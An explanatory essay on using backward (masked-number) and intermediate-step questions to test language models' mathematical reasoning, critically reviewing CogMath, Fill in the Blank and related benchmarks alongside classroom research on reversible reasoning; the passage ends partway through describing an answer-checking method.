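# Backward questions and intermediate-step questions as tests of a language model's reasoning

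## The questions these tests ask

Researchers often test language models on mathematics problems, usually by comparing the model's final answer with the correct one. They use backward questions and intermediate-step questions to tell whether the model can work the problem out or got the right number some other way. A backward question gives the answer but hides one of the numbers in the problem, and asks for the hidden number. An intermediate-step question asks about something in the middle of the solution. Either can follow a problem that the model has already answered correctly.

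A small problem from *CogMath* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests that includes both kinds of question, can show how they work: Ali had $21. Then Leila gave him half of her $100. How much money does he have now?

That is the forward question, which runs from the given quantities to the answer. Half of 100 is 50, and 21 + 50 = 71.

For the backward question, the tester hides Leila's $100 and gives the total instead. Ali had $21, Leila gave him half of her money, and now he has $71. How much did Leila have? The solver can subtract 21 from 71 and double the result to get 100. If *a* is Ali's money, *b* is Leila's and *t* is the total, the answer to the forward question is *t* = *a* + *b*/2 and the answer to the backward question is *b* = 2(*t* − *a*).

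Any quantity in the problem can be the hidden number, or masked quantity, not just the 100. In *Fill in the Blank*, Deb, Oza and colleagues (2023) define a backward problem as the original text with one numerical quantity blanked out, together with the original answer, and they count words like "half" as quantities. This problem therefore yields three backward questions, which differ in difficulty. Recovering Ali's $21 takes the same halving as before and then one subtraction, while recovering "half" requires noticing that 50 should be compared with 100. The definition also requires the blank to have a unique value, which rules out some problems. For example, 130 pupils need 4 buses with 40 seats each, but so does any number of pupils from 121 to 160.

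Intermediate-step questions are about either a value or the reason behind a step. The answer to "How much did Leila give Ali?" is a value, so a computer can check it against the correct answer, 50. This is also a sub-question, because a solver can answer it separately and needs the answer to solve the full problem. The answer to "Why did Ali receive $50?" is an explanation, which a person or another model has to judge.

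### Models, benchmarks and leaked answers

Models today usually write out steps, called written reasoning or chain of thought, before they answer. These steps look like the working a pupil shows in an exam, so people can easily read them the same way.

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers that researchers use to compare models. Two are common in this field. GSM8K contains elementary word problems roughly like the Ali and Leila problem, with 1,319 in its test set. MATH contains high-school competition problems in subjects such as algebra, geometry and number theory, with 5,000 in its test set. Many researchers use a 500-problem subset called MATH-500. Both datasets also include worked solutions, called reference solutions, from which testers can choose steps to ask about.

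GSM8K and MATH have both been public since 2021, so newer models' training data may include their problems and answers, a problem known as contamination. A contaminated model could produce "71" without doing any addition.

Backward questions only partly prevent a model from answering from memory. The reversed version of a problem is less likely to be on the web than the original, but the number it asks for appears in the original. A model that has memorised the sentence "Leila gave him half of her $100" can therefore fill in the blank.

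### Right answers with wrong steps

Even without contamination, a solver can reach the right answer through unsound reasoning. Suppose a solver thinks that Ali gains whatever Leila keeps. She keeps half of her $100, so the solver adds $50 to Ali's $21 and gets $71. The answer and the arithmetic are right, but Ali gains what Leila gives, which equals what she keeps only because she gave half. If she had given a quarter, the same reasoning would have put Ali at $96 instead of the correct $46.

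Only the "why" question would expose this mistake. The backward question would not, because the solver doubles 50 and gets 100, and neither would a question about the value of the step.

*Step-KTO* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, January 2025) estimates how often a model reaches the right answer with a faulty step along the way. The paper presents a training method that gives a model a yes-or-no verdict on each step as well as on the final answer. The estimate is for the starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model from Meta that had been given some additional training on worked problems. Another model, QwQ-32B-Preview, checked the starting model's MATH-500 solutions that had a correct final answer, looking for the earliest error in each, and flagged at least one wrong step in 27.3% of them. The starting model solved 53.4% of the problems on a single attempt, so this would be about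 73 of 267 solutions.

After three rounds of their training, the figure fell to 19.9%. A comparison method that rewarded only correct final answers lowered it almost as much, to 21.1%, so most of the improvement did not depend on feedback about steps. The judge's false alarms raise all these percentages, and its missed errors lower them.

In *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024) found that Llama-3-8B got an intermediate step wrong but the final answer right in 1.2% of samples, a much lower figure. They gave the model two random whole numbers *x* and *y*, each below 100,000, and asked for 3*x*, then 2*y*, then 3*x* + 2*y*. It got 3*x* right 80% of the time, 2*y* 98% of the time, and the sum only 42% of the time.

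Lin and colleagues' figure is a share of correctly answered problems, whereas Ton and colleagues' is a share of all problems. Dividing 1.2 by 42 converts Ton and colleagues' figure to about 3% of correct answers, which is still only around a tenth of the Step-KTO rate.

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the remaining gap. In the arithmetic task, the last line uses both earlier lines, so a wrong product will normally make the sum wrong. A competition solution can contain more harmless errors, such as a mistaken remark that the answer never uses, or a claim that is false in general but true for the numbers in the problem. It is also much easier to judge whether a multiplication is wrong than whether a step in a proof-like argument is. There is no reason to expect one rate to hold for all models, and both figures describe small models that are now old.

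The 1.2% is a little strange, though. Suppose a model writes 3*x* = 61,000 when the true value is 60,000, correctly writes 2*y* = 10,000, and then gives the correct total of 70,000, even though the two numbers it wrote add up to 71,000. Perhaps a second error canceled the first, or perhaps the model produced the total without using the numbers it had written down.

### Three things called a solution path

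That last possibility makes the phrase "solution path" slippery. People use it for at least three things.

It can mean a valid route from the problem to the answer. The mathematics determines which routes are valid, and there is often more than one. For Ali and Leila, the obvious route is to halve Leila's 100 and add Ali's 21. But one could also double Ali's 21 to get 42, add Leila's 100 to get 142, and halve that to get 71, without ever computing 50. A solver who did this can still explain why Leila gave $50, but the question is about a step the solver did not take. Testers who take their step questions from a reference solution run into this whenever the model has solved the problem differently.

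It can also mean the reasoning that the model wrote down. Ton and colleagues distinguish this from the correct process in their notation. A problem is a sequence of operations λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and the correct state after step *t* is Xₜ = Λ(Xₜ₋₁, λₜ), where Λ stands for carrying out the operation correctly. The model has its own version, Λᴹ, which may do something else when given the same instruction. Comparing the two shows exactly where a solution goes wrong, which is the first step where the model's state differs from the correct one. In their experiments, they analyse the states that the model writes down.

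Reasoning can also mean the computation inside the network that produced the answer. The same written derivation could come from a model that actually halved 100 and added 21, or from one that retrieved 71 from something like memory and composed plausible steps around it.

Follow-up questions do not remove this difficulty, because the replies are also text. A backward question tests whether the model can solve a related problem, without referring to any particular solution route. An intermediate-step question tests whether the model can compute or justify part of a valid route. Both good and poor replies are evidence of what the model can do, but inferring the underlying computation from them requires a further argument.

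### Working backward in the classroom

Teachers used both kinds of question long before language models existed. The mathematician George Pólya's *How to Solve It* (1945), a guide for teachers and students, lists questions for solvers to ask themselves. In the summary that UC Riverside's mathematics department provides, Pólya tells the solver to check each step while carrying out a plan, and then asks two separate questions afterwards: "Can you check the result? Can you check the argument?" He evidently thought a student could pass one of these checks and fail the other.

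The book also has an entry on working backwards. Haspel (2006), in *How To Solve It*, quotes the rule that Pólya took from the Greek mathematician Pappus: "start from what is required and assume what is sought as already found." The solver then looks for something from which the desired result would follow, then for something from which that would follow, and so on. Working backwards is a method for finding a solution, while a backward question is a type of problem that can be solved in other ways. For example, the solver can write 21 + *b*/2 = 71 and do ordinary algebra, or try values of *b* until the total is right.

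Psychologists have a related idea, reversibility of thought, which goes back to Jean Piaget's studies of children. Ramful (2009), in *Reversible Reasoning in Multiplicative Situations*, traces how its meaning shifted. For Piaget, it was the ability to follow the same path in both directions, undoing each operation with its inverse. Later researchers in mathematics education mostly used it to mean working from a problem's output to its input, which is much closer to answering a backward question. In an example from his own teaching, Ramful asked 120 trainee teachers to shade three more squares in a grid so that the finished pattern would have rotational symmetry of order 4, and over 90% could not do it. Students found it easier to name the order of symmetry of a finished figure.

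The numbers in a problem can also affect whether students are able to reverse their thinking. Ramful and Olive (2008), in *Reversibility of thought*, found this when they interviewed two eighth-graders who had to work back to missing values in a problem about inverse proportion. Ramful later interviewed six middle-school students and found that fractions and numbers without a common factor kept them from seeing that division would undo a multiplication. Some guessed and checked instead. Presumably Leila's $100 would be harder for a child to recover if she had given away three sevenths of it.

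The best-documented finding is that problems with an unknown starting amount are harder than problems with an unknown result. An example is "Bob got 2 cookies, and now he has 5. How many did he have in the beginning?" Nathan and Koedinger (2000), in *Teachers' and Researchers' Beliefs About the Development of Algebraic Reasoning*, cite a 1983 study by Riley, Greeno and Heller in which first-graders solved 100% of simple problems when the result was unknown and 33% when the starting amount was. The gap is smaller among older students but persists. One group of 76 high-school students answered 64% of problems correctly when the result was unknown and 50% when the starting amount was. In a second group of 171, the figures were 70% and 46%.

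In one problem from that research, a waiter named Ted multiplies his hourly wage by the 6 hours he worked, adds $66 in tips, and gets $81.90. Students had to find his wage. They had all studied algebra, but instead of using it, on more than half of such story problems they "unwound" the story, here by subtracting the tips and then dividing by 6. Unwinding and guess-and-test succeeded about 70% of the time, and manipulating symbols about half the time. The form of the question also had a large effect. In both groups, students did slightly better on a story with an unknown start than on a bare equation with an unknown result, so the effect of wording could outweigh that of direction. Turning a forward question into a backward one usually changes its wording as well.

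Deb and colleagues cite Ramful and Olive when they raise the same issue for language models, asking whether the backward direction is harder. If it is, a model can do worse on backward questions without having memorised the forward answers. First-graders who solve every result-unknown problem have not memorised them all, yet they fail two thirds of the start-unknown ones. A drop in the score is evidence of memorisation only to the extent that it exceeds the drop caused by the added difficulty, and measuring that excess requires a comparison beyond the two scores.

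## CogMath: step questions and backward questions in one benchmark

Liu and colleagues presented CogMath, the source of the Ali and Leila problem, at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. For each problem, the benchmark includes an intermediate-step question, a backward question and seven other variations. They write that the first two test "whether the model can trace back through its reasoning pathway". The scores support only the narrower conclusion that the models could usually explain a step in a solution someone else had written, and that hiding a number for the backward question lowered their scores on easy problems but often not on hard ones.

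### Nine variations on each problem

The design follows three stages that psychologists distinguish in human problem solving: understanding the problem, solving it, and looking back over the solution. Liu and colleagues divide these stages into nine "dimensions", each a way of altering the problem or asking about it. For Ali and Leila, where the original answer is 71, the variations look roughly like this:

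| Stage | Dimension | Version of the problem | Passing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 1. Paraphrase | Jacob has $21 and Emily shares half of her $100 | 71 |
| | 2. Scrambled words | The words of each clause are out of order | Anything but 71 |
| | 3. Missing condition | Ali has "some money" and Leila gives him half of hers | Anything but 71 |
| | 4. Irrelevant condition | Ali also counts his money twice beforehand | 71 |
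| Solving | 5. Analogous problem | Comic books replace the dollars | 71 |
| | 6. New numbers | Ali has $30 and Leila has $120 | 90 |
| | 7. Redefined concept | "Half" now means one third | About 54.33 |
| Looking back | 8. Step question | Why does a certain step hold? | An explanation |
| | 9. Backward question | Leila's $100 is missing and the total is $71 | 100 |

A model masters a problem, in their sense, only if it passes in every dimension.

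### How GPT-4 writes the questions

GPT-4 does almost all the work of building the benchmark, in three roles with different prompts. The "inquiry agent" writes a question, and the "judge agent" accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the inquiry agent tries again, up to ten times. If no attempt succeeds, Liu and colleagues leave that dimension out for that problem. The "reference agent" supplies the correct answer when the answer does not follow automatically. Liu and colleagues also tested GPT-4, so on step questions it wrote both the reference explanations and some of the explanations under test.

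For a step question, the inquiry agent receives the problem and its reference solution, picks a step, and asks about it. In the prompt's example, Gloria is choosing between a pair of boots and two pairs of heels. One pair of heels costs $33, the other costs twice as much, and together they cost $5 less than the boots. In the reference solution, the second pair costs $66, both pairs cost $99, and the boots cost $104. The example question is "Why do the heels together cost 99". The judge's prompt has a similar example about Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three and bakes with four, and the question is why she sells exactly 9.

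Both examples reveal the value of the step, so a model only has to find where the 99 came from, not work out what the heels cost together. In a problem with so few numbers, there are few candidates. "How much do the heels cost together?" would be harder for a model whose reasoning had gone wrong. GPT-4 tends to imitate the examples in its prompt, so many of the real step questions probably have this form too.

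The steps also come from the reference solution, not from the tested model. None of the prompts includes the model's own written reasoning, so a question may be about a step the model never took. Explaining such a step shows some understanding of the problem, but not an ability to trace back through the model's own reasoning.

Grading is another weak point. The reference agent answers the "why" question from the reference solution, but Liu and colleagues do not describe how they compared the tested model's explanation with that answer. A lenient judge would give every model high scores.

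Backward questions are easier to mark. The format follows earlier masked-number tests. The inquiry agent picks a number in the problem, records it as the answer, and replaces it with a letter. In the Gloria example, it hides the "five", gives the price of the boots as $104, and asks for the missing number. This number is one of the easier ones to recover, because the solver only has to find the 99 as before and subtract it from 104. GPT-4 can choose any number in the problem, so the backward score averages over questions of quite different difficulty.

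The judge agent must check that the new question changes only the unknown, that it is solvable, and that the recorded answer is right. The prompt includes one bad question, which hides the price of Janet's eggs but adds that she sells 9 a day. The original problem does not state that fact, which would give the solver an intermediate step.

The example of a good question is less reassuring, because its sample reasoning shows that the hidden number works but not that it is the only number that works. A robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber and half as much white, 3 bolts in all, and the question hides the 2. The sample reasoning puts 2 back in, finds that the total is still 3, and concludes that the question is good. A version of the bus problem that hid the 130 would pass the same check, because 130 pupils do need 4 buses of 40 seats. But 125 pupils also need 4 buses, and a model that answered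 125 would be marked wrong. Five annotators with undergraduate degrees checked 500 problems and agreed with the judge on 95.0% of backward questions and 99.0% of step questions. But they worked from the same template as the judge, so they may have overlooked the same fault.

### What the models scored

The table gives scores in percent for GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini-1.5-Flash. These models date from 2023 and 2024 and are far from the strongest models of late 2026.

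| Model | Dataset | Forward | Paraphrase | Irrelevant condition | Step question | Backward question | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | MATH | 75.8 | 73.7 | 73.2 | 94.3 | 72.7 | 39.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | MATH | 48.2 | 48.6 | 48.6 | 82.3 | 55.6 | 17.6 |
| Gemini-1.5 | MATH | 61.5 | 60.2 | 59.1 | 88.7 | 69.6 | 29.1 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.4 | 88.6 | 94.6 | 97.6 | 82.8 | 67.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 83.8 | 73.0 | 81.6 | 89.9 | 66.8 | 42.4 |
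| Gemini-1.5 | GSM8K | 92.2 | 77.3 | 82.1 | 90.7 | 78.6 | 50.0 |

Liu and colleagues conclude from the step questions that models are good at explaining reasoning steps, which seems right. Their claim that these questions rule out correct answers reached by luck or by recognizing a pattern is much harder to accept. GPT-4 got 24.2% of the MATH problems wrong but failed only 5.7% of the step questions. If both scores cover the same set of problems, GPT-4 passed the step question on at least three quarters of the problems it got wrong, because step failures can account for at most 5.7 of those 24.2 percentage points. The same calculation gives at least 66% for GPT-3.5 and 71% for Gemini-1.5.

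A model can pass the step question and still fail the problem, just as a pupil can understand the second step of a solution and go wrong at the fifth. But if a model usually passes the step question whether or not it can solve the problem, passing is weak evidence that a correct answer came from sound reasoning. Failing the step question would be more informative, but it rarely happens.

#### The relative pass rate

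Overall scores mix problems that the model solved with problems that it did not. To separate them, Liu and colleagues define a relative pass rate for each dimension *i*:

RPRᵢ = |Passᵢ ∩ Pass| / |Pass|

Here Pass is the set of problems that the model answered correctly in their original form, and Passᵢ is the set of problems for which it passed the question in dimension *i*. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 problems and answers the backward question correctly for 60 of those 80 and for 10 of the other 20. Its backward score over all 100 problems is 70%, but its relative pass rate is 60/80, or 75%.

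The overall scores limit this rate to a range. On GSM8K, GPT-4 solved 95.4% of the problems forward and 82.8% backward, so its relative pass rate for backward questions must lie between 82% and 87%. On MATH the range is 64% to 96%, which is too wide to show whether GPT-4 could nearly always reverse a problem it had solved or often could not.

Even a perfectly measured relative pass rate needs a baseline. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each problem on any try, it will fail about a fifth of the problems it has solved when asked them again. CogMath does not repeat questions unchanged, but its paraphrase and irrelevant-condition questions are fairly similar to a repeat.

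#### Is backward harder?

Liu and colleagues say that models are better suited to forward reasoning and struggle to work back from a conclusion to the conditions. The GSM8K scores are consistent with this. GPT-4 scored 12.6 points lower on backward questions than on forward ones, GPT-3.5 scored 17.0 points lower, and Gemini-1.5 scored 13.6 points lower. On MATH, GPT-4 scored only 3.1 points lower on backward questions, while GPT-3.5 scored 7.4 points higher and Gemini-1.5 scored 8.1 points higher.

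The most likely reason is that knowing the answer to a hard problem helps a lot. A competition problem may depend on an idea that the solver has to find, but someone who already has the answer can sometimes try small whole numbers in the blank until one fits. Selection may also have raised the scores, since the problems left out because GPT-4 could not write an acceptable backward question may have been harder than average. The models may also have remembered some of the original problems, including the hidden number. We can't tell from the scores which of these explanations are correct.

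The MATH result also depends somewhat on the prompt. When Liu and colleagues added one worked example, Gemini-1.5's backward score on MATH fell from 69.6% to 61.9%, about the same as its forward score without an example. GPT-4's backward score fell only from 72.7% to 72.0%.

On GSM8K, part of the drop on backward questions has nothing to do with direction. Paraphrasing alone lowered GPT-4's score by 6.8 points, more than half of its drop on backward questions, and Gemini-1.5 did worse on paraphrases than on backward questions. Adding an irrelevant condition lowered GPT-4's score by only 0.8 points. Depending on which of these two changes is the baseline, backward questions lowered GPT-4's score by a further 6 to 12 points, GPT-3.5's by 6 to 15, and Gemini-1.5's by at most 3 or 4. Some of this remaining drop may simply be due to added difficulty, like the difficulty first-graders have when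 the starting amount is unknown.

#### DeepSeek-R1

The strongest model in the paper is DeepSeek-R1, an early 2025 model that reasons at length before it answers. Liu and colleagues give R1 a combined score for the step and backward questions of 75.3% on MATH and 85.6% on GSM8K, compared with forward scores of 98.2% and 96.7%. If the combined score requires passing both questions, then for at least 22.9% of the MATH problems, R1 solved the problem but failed a follow-up question. This disagreement between forward and follow-up answers is much clearer than in the older models' scores.

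The cause is less clear. Liu and colleagues compare R1 with the company's earlier DeepSeek-V2.5, which had a combined score of 68.1% on MATH, and take the improvement as a sign of a deeper understanding of the reasoning process. But the forward score rose by 23.5 points between the two models, and the combined score by only 7.2. Something that better problem solving did not fix kept the combined score down. It could be a real weakness in reversing problems, or it could be blanks with more than one correct value, which would lower even a perfect solver's score. The combined score was lowest in geometry, at 63.7%, and highest in prealgebra, at 81.5%, which fits either explanation. Someone would have to check the failed questions by hand to find out.

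### The cost of having to pass everything

CogMath is best known for its claim that the mathematical abilities of language models "are overestimated by 30%-40%". Liu and colleagues use the better wording "may be overestimated" in a summary for general readers. The figure is the difference, in percentage points, between a model's forward score and the share of problems on which it passed in every dimension. For GPT-4 on MATH, this is 75.8 minus 39.3, or 36.5 points. The range is approximate, and some models fall well outside it. Llama2-13B lost only 9.8 points on MATH because its forward score was just 10.6, while DeepSeek-R1 lost 53.4.

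The rule alone can produce a drop of this size. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of passing each of nine tests, independently of the others. It will pass all nine on 0.95⁹, or 63%, of the problems. CogMath would count the 32-point gap between 95% and 63% as overestimated ability. With twenty tests, the gap would be 59 points.

Failures are not really independent, though. If they all fell on the same problems, the model would pass everything on 95% of problems, and the rule would not lower its score. The less the failures cluster, the more the rule lowers the score.

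Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, measured this clustering with nine models and six datasets, mostly of classification questions. They presented each question in 24 ways, varying features such as the wording, the examples in the prompt and the randomness of the output, and counted the questions on which a model gave the same answer all 24 times. On a set of film reviews, where accuracy was 95 to 97%, models were fully consistent on 81 to 94% of the questions. If errors were independent, that figure would have been 33 to 54%. So errors cluster strongly, and the simple multiplication above overstates how much the rule lowers scores. But these changes were much milder than hiding a number or redefining a word.

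The most direct evidence comes from scoring the same answers under two rules. Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025), in *VAR-MATH*, turned the numbers in competition problems into variables and generated up to five versions of each problem. The loose score averages over all versions, while the strict score counts a problem only if the model got every version right. Light-R1-7B-DS, a small model trained with reinforcement learning, scored 78.6% on the original problems from a 2023 American contest. On the new versions, its loose score was 75.8% and its strict score was 54.9%. The strict rule accounts for 20.9 of the 23.7 points it appears to lose, and the new problems account for the other 2.8.

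The loss does not always divide this way. Qwen2.5-MATH-7B, without reinforcement learning, fell from 36.9% on the same contest to 22.7% by the loose rule and 2.0% by the strict one. Yao and colleagues interpret the 14-point loss when only the numbers change as a sign that the model had memorized some of the originals, and the result does suggest this. Stronger models still lose more from the strict rule than from the change of numbers. On a harder 2025 contest, OpenAI's o4-mini-high scored 93.4% on the originals, 87.0% by the loose rule and 76.7% by the strict one.

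A strict failure can come from a slip that the model would not repeat or from a version that it cannot solve. Extra attempts help to separate these. In *Beyond Compression* (2026), models had 16 tries at each of three paraphrases, and one correct try was enough to count a paraphrase as solved. At the end of its post-training, Qwen3-8B solved at least one paraphrase of 90% of the problems and all three paraphrases of 87%, so hardly any problems depended on the wording for that model. The figures for DSMath-7B were 45% and 20%, so some of its failures look like real sensitivity to wording, although 16 tries leave a lot of room for luck.

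Strict scoring measures reliability, so it is the better choice for someone who needs a calculation to be right every time. *UGMathBench* (2025), a set of undergraduate problems with randomized numbers, justifies a similar measure, called effective accuracy, on the grounds that proper reasoning should work for every version of a problem. But a model can reason correctly and still make a mistake one time in twenty, so a low strict score does not show that its correct forward answers came from something other than reasoning.

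#### Tests that ask for something else

CogMath also tests more than different versions of the same problem. In the scrambled version of Ali and Leila, the words are out of order, but most readers could put them back and get 71. A model that does this fails, while one that gives any other number passes, even if it made a mistake. GPT-4 failed 41.1% of the scrambled MATH questions, and Liu and colleagues report that the much weaker Llama2-13B did better than GPT-4 in this dimension and on missing conditions. They suggest that stronger models "over-correct" unsolvable problems into solvable ones, which is plausible. Llama2-13B must also benefit from how seldom it reaches the original answer to any question. In the redefinition dimension, a model has to treat "half" as meaning one third. This was R1's main weakness, with a relative pass rate of 61.7%, and it seems to test the ability to follow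 odd instructions at least as much as mathematics.

Under the strict rule, the benchmark's own errors also accumulate. In each of the eight dimensions that use a judge agent, annotators accepted between 95.0% and 99.2% of the questions. Multiplying the eight rates gives 0.82, so if the errors were independent, about 18% of problems would contain at least one question that did not test what it was meant to. This rough calculation is not from the paper, and the share would be smaller if errors clustered on awkward problems.

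Wrong reference answers matter more, because they cause correct responses to be marked wrong. The annotators checked the reference answers for dimensions 5 to 8 and accepted between 95.2% and 98.6%. By the same rough calculation, about 13% of problems would have at least one faulty reference answer, and a perfect solver would probably fail most of those problems. These errors are too few to explain R1's loss of 53.4 points on MATH, but they could account for a sizeable part of GPT-4's loss of 28.3 points on GSM8K.

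The published tables are not entirely consistent either. GPT-4 passed all nine dimensions on 67.1% of GSM8K problems but passed only 65.7% of the questions with a missing condition. Skipped questions could explain this if a problem with no valid question in some dimension counts as a pass there. GPT-4 also passed the whole understanding stage on 85.1% of the problems but passed only 69.2% of the scrambled questions, which belong to that stage. Skipped questions cannot explain this second gap, because a simple rule scrambles every problem and there should be nothing to skip. Perhaps the stage scores leave out the scrambled questions.

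Liu and colleagues also tested the models on MExam, a set of 6,353 questions that they collected from 50 Chinese exercise books and say the models had not trained on. GPT-4's score on it fell from 80.7% to 36.4%, and they rightly conclude that contamination is not the only cause of the overestimate. They also blame "an excessive imitation of superficial patterns of reasoning", but this doesn't follow from the drop, because requiring a model to pass every test lowers its scores on new problems as well as old ones.

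A later benchmark, *SMART* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), has the same difficulty with newer models. It gives models four tasks for each problem, based on Pólya's stages of problem solving, and an "All-Pass Score" for succeeding at all four. OpenAI's o3 got 91.4% of the final answers right but had an All-Pass Score of 64.9%. GPT-5 got 94.5% right and had an All-Pass Score of 61.2%. Hou and colleagues take gaps like these to mean that models often fail at particular parts of problem solving even when their answer is correct.

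For GPT-5, nearly all of the gap comes from a single task. It scored 93.4% at translating problems into a formal language that a solver program could run, and 98.5% at the arithmetic. But it scored 66.9% at naming the kind of error planted in a solution, from six categories such as "omitted steps" and "logical disorder", and then correcting it. A model that picks the wrong category fails the task before it can attempt the correction. A model's All-Pass Score can't exceed its lowest task score, so GPT-5's could be at most 66.9%, however well it solved the problems.

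## Recovering a masked number in school word problems

CogMath's backward questions follow an existing format. Earlier work used it mainly to check a model's forward answers, and Deb and colleagues were the first to study it directly, in 2023. In their tests, GPT-4 solved 92.8% of a set of GSM8K problems forward but only 38.6% backward. Their later experiments with a weaker model suggest that much of this gap came from the wording of the questions.

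### Blanking the second number

A program converts each problem by splitting it into words and finding those that express a number, such as "$42", "80%", "three", "twice" or "half". It replaces the second of these with a blank. It leaves the rest of the text unchanged, including the question at the end, and adds the original answer after it.

In one problem, Lana picks 36 tulips and 37 roses and uses 70, leaving 3 extra. The backward version blanks the 37, keeps the question of how many extra flowers she picked, and adds the answer, 3. In the Ali and Leila problem, the program would blank "half" because the $21 comes first.

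The program found a second number in 1,272 of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems and skipped the other 47. It also converted all 1,000 problems in SVAMP and all 600 in MultiArith, two sets of shorter arithmetic problems. (A later test, *ReverseMath* (2026), looks up number words in several languages.) The program picks the number by a fixed rule, so ease of recovery doesn't influence the choice, as it might when GPT-4 picks the number for CogMath. But the program doesn't check whether the number can be recovered.

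### When the blank has one value

A word problem works like a function that takes the given numbers *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, and returns an answer *A* = *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …). The backward question supplies *A* and every given number except *x*₂, and the model must find the *x*₂ that makes the equation true. If *f* always rises as *x*₂ rises, or always falls, only one value can work.

This is the case in a problem about Kylar, who buys 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of the price, and pays $64. If the 60 is masked, the eight full-price glasses cost $40 and the other eight cost 0.4*p* dollars, where *p* is the missing percentage. So 40 + 0.4*p* = 64, and *p* can only be 60.

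Rounding can allow several values for the masked number, as in the bus problem. *MetaMath* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) quotes a GSM8K problem of this kind, in which Tonya enters a hamburger-eating contest. Each hamburger weighs 4 ounces, last year's winner ate 84 ounces, and Tonya has to eat 22 hamburgers to win, because 21 would only tie. Deb and colleagues' rule would mask the 84, but 85, 86 and 87 ounces also lead to 22 hamburgers.

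When a problem asks for a maximum, the masked number can't always be recovered. Suppose a long jumper's first jump is 5 meters, the second is masked, and the question asks for the longer of the two. If the answer is 6 meters, the second jump was 6 meters, but if the answer is 5, it could have been any length up to 5 meters. Problems about differences can have two solutions. If Tom is 10 and he and his sister are 3 years apart, she is 7 or 13.

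Sometimes the answer doesn't depend on the missing number. In one SVAMP problem that Deb and colleagues print as a sample, a bus has 28 children on it. At a stop 82 get on and some get off, which leaves 30, and the question is how many more got on than got off. The answer is 30 − 28 = 2, however many got on. If the 82 is blanked, any whole number from 2 upward fits the story, although they state that "every question-answer pair has a unique blank".

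Deb and colleagues checked GSM8K for this fault by reading 50 problems that their strongest method had failed, and found no blank that was irrelevant to the answer. A sample that small could have missed a fault that affected 5% of the failures. They report no such check for SVAMP, so its backward scores deserve less trust.

In 10 of the 50 failures they found the opposite situation, where the text alone is enough to find the number. In one problem, Carla has octuplets and dresses 3/4 of them in purple and a blank fraction in blue. The blank is 1/4, regardless of the later question about the babies who wear bows. In another, Ian cuts a board into a blank number of pieces, and the text then mentions "the longer piece" and "the shorter piece", so the blank is two.

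Deb and colleagues suggest that the model may reason poorly, or that the prompt may have pushed it to use the supplied answer when it didn't need to. Either way, a fifth of the sampled failures were on questions that didn't require backward reasoning, and a correct reply to one of those questions wouldn't be evidence of it.

### The drop in 2023

Deb and colleagues gave each model eight worked examples and asked for written reasoning. These are the scores in percent, all for models from 2023 or earlier:

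| Problems | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | PaLM-2 | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K forward | 92.8 | 58.4 | 60.5 | 37.0 |
| GSM8K backward | 38.6 | 10.8 | 15.2 | 6.8 |
| SVAMP forward | 90.5 | 79.1 | 73.7 | 70.3 |
| SVAMP backward | 43.9 | 20.4 | 11.2 | 20.3 |
| MultiArith forward | 97.8 | 97.0 | 95.7 | 89.2 |
| MultiArith backward | 54.8 | 14.5 | 6.3 | 11.0 |

They offer two possible explanations: backward problems may be harder in themselves, or the models may have seen too few of them in training.

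The MultiArith scores suggest that the models may often have misunderstood what the question was asking for. MultiArith problems are easy, and the one about Lana's flowers needs only 70 + 3 − 36. If the difficulty lay in reversing a calculation, the models should have done better on these problems than on GSM8K, where the calculations are longer. But PaLM-2 scored only 6.3% on MultiArith, against 15.2% on GSM8K, and GPT-3.5 did only slightly better on MultiArith than on GSM8K.

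### Writing *x* instead of a blank

The original format is confusing because the question of how many extra flowers Lana picked is immediately followed by its answer, and the model has to go back and fill in a blank. Deb and colleagues tried having GPT-3.5 restate the problem before solving it. In one version, the worked examples restated problems in ordinary language. For instance, workers plant "some trees", there are 21 trees afterwards, and the task is to find how many were planted. In the other version, the workers plant *x* trees, and the task is to find *x*.

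| GPT-3.5's backward score (%) | GSM8K | SVAMP | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original blank | 10.8 | 20.4 | 14.5 |
| Restated in ordinary language | 19.7 | 32.6 | 40.5 |
| Restated with *x* | 36.1 | 37.8 | 71.7 |

The missing numbers were the same in every row. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 scored 47.6 points lower on backward questions than on forward ones, and restating the problem with *x* recovered 25.3 of those points. On MultiArith, restating recovered 57.2 of the 82.5 points lost. So more than half of the drop on these two datasets was not due to an inability to find the missing number.

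Clearer wording accounts for only part of the improvement, because an *x* also suggests writing an equation. The model could also introduce mistakes while restating the problem. Even one of the worked examples in the paper's prompts contains such a mistake. Natalia originally sells a blank number of clips to her friends, but in the restated version she sells clips to *x* of her friends.

Deb and colleagues tried these variations only with GPT-3.5, so GPT-4's score of 38.6% comes from the original blank format, and it is unknown how much replacing the blank with an *x* would have raised it.

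#### Handing the algebra to a program

They also tested a method in which GPT-3.5 writes a Python program to calculate the answer. This scored 9.3% on GSM8K with the original blank, slightly worse than written reasoning. An ordinary program computes unknown quantities from known ones, so the model still has to reverse the calculation before it can write the code.

An equation solver can reverse the calculation for the model. If Natalia sells *x* clips in April and half as many in May, and 72 in total, the model can write *x* + *x*/2 = 72, following the order of the story, and the solver finds that *x* is 48. The best single method combined a Python program, an equation solver and a restatement with *x*. It reached 48.7% on GSM8K, 12.6 points more than restating with *x* alone and less than 10 points below the forward score of 58.4%. Reversing the calculation therefore seems to have been difficult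 for GPT-3.5, but less so than the original drop suggests. The comparison slightly favors the backward problems, since GPT-3.5 had no software for the forward ones.

### Choosing among nine answers

The highest GSM8K score in the paper, 65.3%, comes from combining three methods. GPT-3.5 answers each backward question three times with each method, giving nine answers. It then checks each distinct answer by putting it in the blank, solving the problem forward, and reporting whether the result matches the supplied answer.

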